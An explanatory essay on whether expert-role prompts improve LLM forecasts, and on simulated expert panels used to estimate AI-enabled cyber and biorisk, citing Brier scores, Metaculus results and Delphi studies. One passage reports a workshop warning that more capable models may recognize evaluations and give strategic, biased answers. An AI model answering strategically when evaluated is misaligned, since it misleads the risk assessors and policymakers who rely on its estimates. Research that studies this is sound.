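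## Forecasts made in an expert's role

If a model forecasts whether a company will go bankrupt by December, anyone can check the forecast once December has passed. Its score depends only on the number given and on what happened, whereas a model grader may reward polish. The model also can't have memorized the answer in training, because the answer wasn't available yet. The research organization Epoch AI makes this point about ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions. Metaculus (2026), a platform that runs forecasting tournaments for people and AI systems, gives the same reason for testing models this way.

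### Scoring a probability

For yes-or-no questions, researchers usually use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − o)² over all N questions

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

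Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven of them happen. Each event that happens adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each one that doesn't adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81:

(7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25

The forecaster favored the correct outcome seven times out of ten but scored no better than someone who said 50% every time. If she had said 70% each time, she would have had a better score of 0.21. A role that made a model sound more confident without making it better informed could therefore easily worsen its score.

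### 2,368 economists and none

Every quarter, the European Central Bank surveys a panel of professional forecasters about the euro area's economy. In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) had GPT-4o answer this survey in the roles of 2,368 different economists, and then again without those roles.

The researchers took the roles from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million synthetic descriptions of people. They searched it for monetary policy terms, then removed near-duplicates and descriptions that named real people. A smaller model checked that each remaining description dealt with the euro area, showed some depth in monetary policy and had a neutral tone. GPT-4o then played each economist in 50 rounds of the survey, from early 2013 to spring 2025. In each prompt, the researchers gave it the date, the bank's latest press release and current economic figures,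 and asked for forecasts of inflation, core inflation, growth and unemployment. For the baseline, they left out the description and ran each round 100 times.

These forecasts are quantities rather than probabilities, so Iadisernia and Camassa measured how far each group's median forecast was from the real figure. The average errors with and without the roles differed by 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). The errors mostly ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points, so the roles made almost no practical difference.

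The forecasts were still reasonably accurate. In the rounds up to 2023, GPT-4o's median error equaled the human panel's in seven of sixteen comparisons. GPT-4o did better on growth two years ahead (an error of 0.60 points, compared with 0.90 for the panel), and the panel did better on current-year unemployment (0.10, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4o).

Some of this accuracy may have come from memory, since 44 of the 50 rounds date from before 2024 and GPT-4o's training data runs to October 2023. GPT-4o missed the following year's inflation by almost a full percentage point on average, about as much as the panel did, so it wasn't simply reciting the outcomes. Accuracy was broadly similar in the six later rounds, but six are too few to show whether memory helped. The researchers also mention that the prompt included the survey's past medians, so GPT-4o may have started from the human panel's previous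 forecasts.

The simulated economists hardly disagreed with one another. In a typical round, the middle half of them gave the same figure for current-year inflation, while the middle half of the human panel spanned 0.2 points. The check for a neutral tone may have contributed by removing the most opinionated characters. The researchers seem to have removed only the biography for the baseline, so that prompt still told GPT-4o that it was participating in a survey of professional forecasters. Their result is therefore best read as showing that a detailed biography adds nothing to that short statement.

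Iadisernia and Camassa report a contrary result from Hansen and colleagues, who worked with the equivalent American survey and built roles by hand from the education, employers and jobs of its real participants. Replacing these roles with a generic forecaster prompt measurably lowered accuracy. One possible reason is that naming a real forecaster's employer gives the model useful information, because the model may have learned what that bank tends to predict. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

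### An identity or a procedure

Expert prompts often assign the model an identity and also prescribe a procedure. For example, a prompt might include the identity "You are a superforecaster" (someone with an exceptionally accurate record in forecasting tournaments). It might also include the instruction "Start from how often similar events have happened", which is the base rate.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested many of these instructions separately. In the first study, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench about events in late 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt only asked for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added or changed one idea. The second study used the same questions, added the reasoning models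 o1 and o1-mini, and tested 18 longer prompts. Some combined ideas from the first study, and others came from earlier research or from OpenAI's and Anthropic's prompt-writing tools.

The table shows some of the estimated changes in Brier score relative to the control. A negative number is an improvement.

| Prompt | Main content | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Short superforecaster role | Identity | −0.001 |
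| Long superforecaster role | Identity, in more detail | −0.002 |
| Start from the base rate | Procedure | −0.011 |
| Imagine 100 similar cases | Procedure | −0.014 |
| Odds under different conditions, written by superforecasters | Procedure | +0.023 |
| Bayesian reasoning | Procedure | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers, evaluate them, pick one | Procedure | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last three changes were statistically significant, and all three made the forecasts worse. The base-rate prompt and the one about 100 similar cases helped in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between questions and models. But in the second study, no combination of prompts reliably improved accuracy in either analysis. Schoenegger and colleagues conclude that prompting has a negligible effect on forecasting.

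The short role described the model as "a highly accurate superforecaster, known for making well-calibrated predictions". Forecasts made with this role averaged 17 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. They were somewhat more extreme but no more accurate, which resembles the way roles can change stated confidence. A rough calculation from the reported statistics rules out an improvement of more than about 0.012 from this role.

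The most surprising failure was the prompt written by superforecasters. It had the model turn the question into a statement and give odds that it was true. The model then had to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the original statement assuming each related one was true, and settle on final odds. This might help a person who knows which related events matter, but it made the models less accurate and raised their average forecast to 50%.

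Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the Bayesian prompt failed because the models superficially mimicked the method without being able to reason that way. This would fit the view that models imitate expert writing, but a lack of current evidence could also explain the failure. The models had instructions to update their estimate on each new piece of information, but they received only the question and had to draw evidence from training data that was at least several months out of date. Their forecasts were further from 50% with this prompt than with any other in the first study.

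The lack of news also limits what the null result for the role can show. One question was whether a French weather station would be warmer on December 15 than on December 8, 2024. A real superforecaster without a weather report would also say close to 50%.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave models news summaries and compared two prompts. The ordinary prompt called the model a superforecaster. The other asked it to write a script in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the question on the day the answer becomes known. Most models did worse with the script. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199, and that of Claude 3.6 Sonnet from 0.181 to 0.235. Lu specified in the script prompt that the two men never get things wrong, because otherwise the model sometimes had them sigh over a failed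 prediction. This instruction may have discouraged moderate probabilities such as 60%, though Lu didn't test whether it caused the worse scores.

### People with a superforecaster to consult

An expert role might also affect the people who use the model. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested this in November 2023 with models that are now several generations old. The 991 people in the final sample forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea that December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo prompted as an experienced superforecaster, and another the same model prompted to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group could consult an older, weaker model that was told not to forecast.

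Both groups with GPT-4 Turbo made smaller errors than the control group, by 24% with the superforecaster and 28% with the biased assistant. The difference between these two groups wasn't significant (p = .391). But when the researchers asked the assistants the question about migrants directly, the superforecaster's forecast was 20% too high and the biased assistant's was 471% too high.

Much of the tie came from a question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. The researchers suspect that many participants confused this figure with Bitcoin's price, and the biased assistant's inflated numbers happened to bring people closer to the truth. With that question removed, the superforecaster group did better than the biased group (p = .024). But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the result needs replication.

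The experiment gives little evidence about the effect of the title "superforecaster", because the prompt also told the model to find similar past events, start from their base rates and give uncertainty intervals, and no group used an unprompted GPT-4 Turbo. The control group's assistant was weaker and would not give numbers, so either difference could explain why that group did worst.

### How well AI systems forecast now

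AI forecasting has improved so much that these older scores no longer describe it. In a tournament from January to April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are AI systems that research and answer questions automatically. The teams had 99 questions in common. For an event that happened, the bots' score was:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

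In 2026 the bots averaged −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead was too small to distinguish from chance. A score of −1.25 is roughly what a bot would get for forecasting 79% when the professionals forecast 80%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had averaged −20, which is like forecasting 65% instead of 80%. The professionals still looked stronger as individuals, since Metaculus found that nine of the ten did better than every bot.

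By July, AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The main objection, in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, is that the human scores come from a single round of forecasting in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but it is right that a fixed baseline can't show how people would do today. Another problem is that forecasters see the current prediction market price when they answer ForecastBench's market questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in August that none of the forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price.

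On September 5, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. Other AI systems took second and fifth place, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world, but these results make it hard to argue that AI systems forecast badly.

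### What the good forecasters have in common

All of this is consistent with the null results for roles, because those experiments measured the difference between two prompts, and a model can forecast well or badly under both.

All 65 of Metaculus's own bots shared essentially the same prompt, which began "You are a professional forecaster interviewing for a job", so the role can't account for the differences in their scores. The underlying model mattered a great deal, and so did the amount of reasoning. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in reasoning effort, the one that reasoned more scored higher. With GPT-5.1, the average rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points. Lu also told all twelve of her models that they were superforecasters. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.135 for o3 to 0.274 for GPT-4o mini, which would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

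Combining forecasts helps up to a point. In the comparison with the professionals, the best single bot scored −4.5, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. The software around the model has also become more important. Metaculus's best simple bot, which searches the news once and then answers a single prompt several times, came second of 96 in spring 2025 but 18th of 173 a year later. The bots that overtook it often combine several models and research methods.

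The tournament gives weaker evidence than one might expect that news helps. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but searched in different ways. No search service was clearly the best, and its usual news service's lead over no research was within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 is an older model, and newer ones may make better use of what they find. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen describes its system reading election results in Amharic and following Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He thinks the main advantage of AI systems is that they can do a week's research in half an hour and ground almost every step in base rates.

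Metaculus didn't run its bots without the prompt line calling them professional forecasters, so the tournament can't show whether that line helps. Metaculus reports that prompt wording matters less with stronger models.

Most of this evidence concerns questions with clear answers within a few months. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months, and capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check their forecasts over several years. Conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash, are also harder to assess. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier, and that researchers still expect the models to trail the best superforecasters.

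## Simulated expert panels in risk assessment

Many of the numbers in a risk assessment, unlike forecasts, can never be checked against an outcome. Nobody can observe how many more ransomware attacks would succeed if criminals had an AI system that doesn't exist yet, and engineered epidemics are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency from past cases.

Risk analysts often ask experts to estimate probabilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when specialists assumed that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

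A single expert may be careless or biased, and in a meeting the most confident person can end up setting the number for everyone. The Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s, tries to avoid both problems. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual steps:

1. Every expert reads the same briefing and separately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
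2. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower ones.
3. The experts revise their estimates, and the facilitator may repeat the exchange.
4. The facilitator combines the final estimates, often by averaging them.

The exchange of reasons matters because one person may know something the others have missed. It also takes time and money. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a study with three rounds typically lasts three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. One assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

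A simulated expert panel replaces human experts with a language model that answers once in each of several expert roles. An analyst then combines the answers. The method is tempting because it takes only minutes.

### Nine people and five roles

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI might add to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, it multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Panelists looked at a task from a security benchmark, assumed it was the hardest an AI system could do, and estimated each factor for criminals who had that system.

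The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. The other eight scenarios relied on a simulated panel.

That panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five cybersecurity roles. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that an earlier study had used 50 short roles. The researchers cut these to five to save time and money, and made the descriptions more detailed in the hope of getting more varied answers. They had another Claude model write the profiles. One described a "Red Team Operator" (someone who attacks companies' systems to test them) with experience at Fortune 500 companies and a strong emphasis on stealth.

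In each role, the model worked through the benchmark task, made a first estimate, examined its own confidence and gave a final figure. The simulated experts didn't see one another's answers, because a second round hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. The panel therefore lacked the exchange of reasons that distinguishes a Delphi study from a survey. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

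On the scenario that both panels estimated, the simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the human ones, the total is an eighth. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times the simulated panel's, so the 6% figure alone is a misleading measure of how well the panels agreed.

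The close match on probabilities is also less impressive than it sounds, because both panels received an estimate of each probability without AI, and a probability can't rise above 100%. A simple rule that raised every starting figure a little might have come fairly close to the human answers too, and it would be useful to know how close.

The simulated experts' estimates varied less than the human experts' did. Murray and colleagues say this could be genuine agreement, or the five roles might have been too similar. The human experts also became more uncertain about extreme losses as the imagined AI system became more capable, but the simulated panel's uncertainty showed no such pattern. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to warn people about rare disasters.

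Unlike the human estimates, the simulated ones didn't rise steadily with task difficulty. For some factors, the panel predicted that an AI system able to do a harder task would help criminals less. That can't be right, because the prompt stated that the system could also do all the easier tasks. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task looked, or that their own ranking of the tasks was wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which made it easier to give higher estimates for harder tasks. They also made mistakes, such as one expert's figure of about a third of the starting value, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

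In two of the scenarios without a human panel, the simulated estimates implied that current AI would reduce the total risk. This partly reflected an opinion that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. It was also partly an artifact, because the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the historical data, which removed the rare, very expensive attacks and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and this seems a good reason to follow that advice.

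### Testing a panel on known values

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether a simulated panel can be trusted. (Fritz also worked on the December 2025 study.) They used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, again in five security roles, with a model as facilitator.

Some of the tests had known answers. In these, the researchers hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave the panel the other scores and a description of each agent, and asked for the missing score. In the February version of the paper, the estimated and real scores had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.95 across three benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, using the average score for the type of task as the estimate gave a correlation of 0.79.

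The panels don't seem to have recited scores from memory. Two of the benchmarks came out after the models' training data ended. On the third, the correlation fell to around zero or below when the researchers removed the names and descriptions. In a revised version of the paper, they also asked the models to recall the third benchmark's scores without any other information. GPT-5.1 was off by an average of 18.9 points and Opus by 13.4, compared with 4.5 and 4.9 when the panels had the evidence.

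The panels used the information they received, which counts in their favor, but these questions are much easier than the ones risk analysts ask. In one answer, a simulated expert placed GPT-4o at about 30% because it was weaker than two Claude models with known scores and stronger than OpenAI's o3-mini. An analyst estimating the number of ransomware gangs in a world with better AI has no similar known values to place the estimate between.

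Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an earlier study in which two human panels estimated the chance that criminals with AI help could develop a piece of malware. The estimates covered five levels of AI ability, against a baseline of 25% without AI. All the panels, human and simulated, gave higher estimates for harder tasks. The simulated experts' estimates may have stayed in order because each expert could see its earlier answers.

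The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel was 5.0 points from Panel A, the human panel with the higher estimates, and Opus's was 12.8 points from it. Lorenz and Fritz emphasize that GPT-5.1 came closer to a human panel than the human panels came to each other. But GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B (16.6 − 5.0), and nobody knows which human panel was right.

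Murray and colleagues' simulated experts resembled the more conservative people in their studies, while GPT-5.1 resembled the less conservative panel. Researchers could report either result as agreement with human experts, but a simulated panel can easily match some experts when they disagree this much.

The gap also limits how much matching an expert panel shows about a model's accuracy. If two panels are 16.6 points apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 8.3 points or more on average. A model that has learned from experts' writing may reproduce their mistakes along with their knowledge, as a faithful imitation of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists would. Comparing the model's estimates with actual outcomes can reveal mistakes it shares with the experts.

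Agreement with experts still has value, because an organization that would otherwise hire the same specialists could find a cheap approximation of their judgement useful, even with its faults. Murray and colleagues make this argument when they say that models only need to match human forecasters, not beat them.

### What the roles contributed

To test whether the roles mattered, Lorenz and Fritz replaced all five specialists, including the malware engineer and the compliance officer, with five copies of a superforecaster. The estimates in the malware study moved by an average of 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus, in different directions. The choice of model appears to have mattered more than the roles, since the two models' distances from Panel A differed by almost 8 points.

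Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the panel's calibration comes mainly from the Delphi structure rather than from role-specific knowledge. The swap suggests that the specialist roles added little, but it can't show that the structure added much, because both versions of the panel had the same structure. The comparison also lacks a baseline with no role, since a superforecaster is itself an expert role. The nearest evidence on that is Iadisernia and Camassa's finding that removing 2,368 economists' biographies hardly changed GPT-4o's economic forecasts.

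The roles did show up in the wording of the explanations. In the revised paper, Lorenz and Fritz also ran their panels on the ransomware scenario from the December study and had a model label the reasons that people and simulated experts gave. GPT-5.1's experts mentioned their role or background in 19% of their explanations, Opus's in 10%, and the human experts in none. This is a small example of expert style that real experts don't seem to need when they write for a panel.

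### How many independent opinions a panel contains

One question in the ransomware scenario concerned the average ransom. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The human panel gave the average among victims who pay, as the researchers intended. In both simulated panels, four of the five experts multiplied the two numbers and started from about $165,000.

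The wording was ambiguous, so this reading was understandable. But using five different professions should have made the simulated experts less likely to all choose the same reading, and it helped very little. When the researchers clarified the question, all ten experts gave initial estimates within 6% of $550,000.

The exchange of views then made one panel worse. The only Opus expert that had read the question as intended first estimated $575,000 for the least capable AI system. After seeing a summary in which the other estimates were much lower, it described itself as an outlier and cut its figure to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 expert kept its estimate and explained that the others had probably mixed the payment rate into theirs. A Delphi panel needs members who keep their estimates when they have good reason to. Across the whole scenario, the simulated experts cited the panel's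 average or feedback in roughly half of their explanations, while the human experts did so in fewer than 1%.

Agreement among five simulated experts may therefore be one model repeating itself. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that *n* estimates are equally accurate, that the errors of each have variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of the error in their average is:

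(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of *m* independent estimates has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.8:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2 ≈ 1.2

Adding more roles barely helps when their estimates are highly correlated. At a correlation (r) of 0.8, a thousand estimates are only as informative as about 1.25 independent ones, and 1/r is the limit for a panel of any size. If each estimate is typically off by 10 points, the average of ten is typically off by about 9.1, compared with about 3.2 if they were independent. An analyst who treated the ten as independent would claim almost three times as much precision as the panel has.

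The 0.8 figure is only an illustration. The relevant correlation is between the experts' errors, and measuring it requires questions with known answers, because experts who are all correct will also agree.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. On 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time, whereas nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

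Classifying sentences is very different from estimating the risk of a cyberattack, so the 0.39 doesn't apply directly. But Kohli used models from competing companies, and one model playing five roles would probably make the same errors more often than those models did.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), by contrast, found that different models rarely gave similar answers to security surveys, even when they had the same expert roles. Their similarity to human experts was low and in most cases zero. The researchers describe the simulated answers as largely independent and noisy. Low correlation lets more of the errors cancel out when estimates are averaged, but if the estimates scatter around the wrong value, averaging them produces a more precise wrong value. The researchers recommend simulated experts for exploring ideas, not for replacing individual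 experts' judgements.

### Scarce experts and a substitute with little validation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate risks from AI. Several people who wrote the report, including Murray, had also worked on the December study, so they know the practical difficulties well and have a stake in the method.

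Participants thought human specialists offered the most valid estimates. But people who understand both a field such as biosecurity and recent AI are rare, and collecting their judgements is slow and expensive. Skilled general forecasters could replace some of them, though participants doubted whether forecasters would know enough about technical questions. Participants were strongly interested in finding out whether simulated experts could make up for the shortage. Without some substitute, many risk models will rely on only a few analysts' guesses or will never get built.

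Jackson and colleagues also cite research in which expert roles improved the starting assumptions that models supplied for statistical analyses. The same research found that the models favored well-documented settings and were inconsistent with one another, so it is encouraging but doesn't show that expert roles help in general.

The main worry at the workshop was that simulated experts are new and that researchers have done little to validate them. Analysts usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers can do with floods. They can't do this for catastrophes that haven't occurred, which the models are partly meant to help prevent. Human panels have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that even the human estimates are an uncertain standard because groups of experts disagree.

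Simulated panels are also circular, because a language model is estimating how dangerous language models are. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may be better at recognizing an evaluation and could give biased or even strategic answers. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more, even if it is no more accurate. The workshop report favors combining simulated estimates with human oversight.

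Defenders of simulated panels can point out that the panelists in the December study and in Lorenz and Fritz's main tests were models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1), and that AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then. Murray and colleagues expect risk estimates to improve along with it. They may be right, but an estimate of the number of attackers in a hypothetical world can't be checked against an outcome and corrected the way a forecast of inflation or an election can.

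### Checks that would justify relying on a panel

Checking a simulated panel is cheap compared with convening a human one. The runs in Lorenz and Fritz's revised paper cost about $530 in total, and a model can answer the same question hundreds of times. An analyst could run four checks before using a panel's numbers.

The analyst should test the panel on questions with known answers that resemble the real questions as closely as possible. For cyber risk, an insurer's unpublished records of attacks and losses would be better than benchmark scores. The analyst should score the ranges as well as the best guesses. If the panel gives 90% ranges, about 90% of them should contain the true value. The test also provides the errors needed to calculate *r*.

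The analyst should repeat the procedure without the roles, using the same model, evidence and number of answers. If accuracy doesn't fall, the roles aren't supplying expertise, and reporting the result as several answers from one model would be more honest than presenting it as the view of a panel. A wider spread of answers with the roles isn't enough to justify them, because random variation also widens the spread.

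Researchers can test a simulated panel by changing its inputs. Stronger defenses should lower the estimated chance of a successful attack, and irrelevant details should not change it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports that the simulated experts responded sensibly to changes in attackers' skill and defenders' readiness. But the December panel sometimes lowered its estimates when the AI became more capable, so a panel can pass one such test and fail another. Passing also shows only that the estimates move in the right direction. When Lorenz and Fritz gave a simulated panel newer ice sheet measurements, its median projections of the sheets' contribution to sea level fell by about 20%, but the researchers do not claim that this was the right amount.

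Running the panel on a different underlying model can show how much an estimate depends on the model. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' median estimate for the number of attackers with the most capable AI was 30, up from a starting figure of 10. GPT-5.1's panel estimated 27 and Opus's 175. An analyst who had used only one of these models would not have known that the other's estimate differed by a factor of six. But two models can agree and both be wrong, as they were about the ransom.
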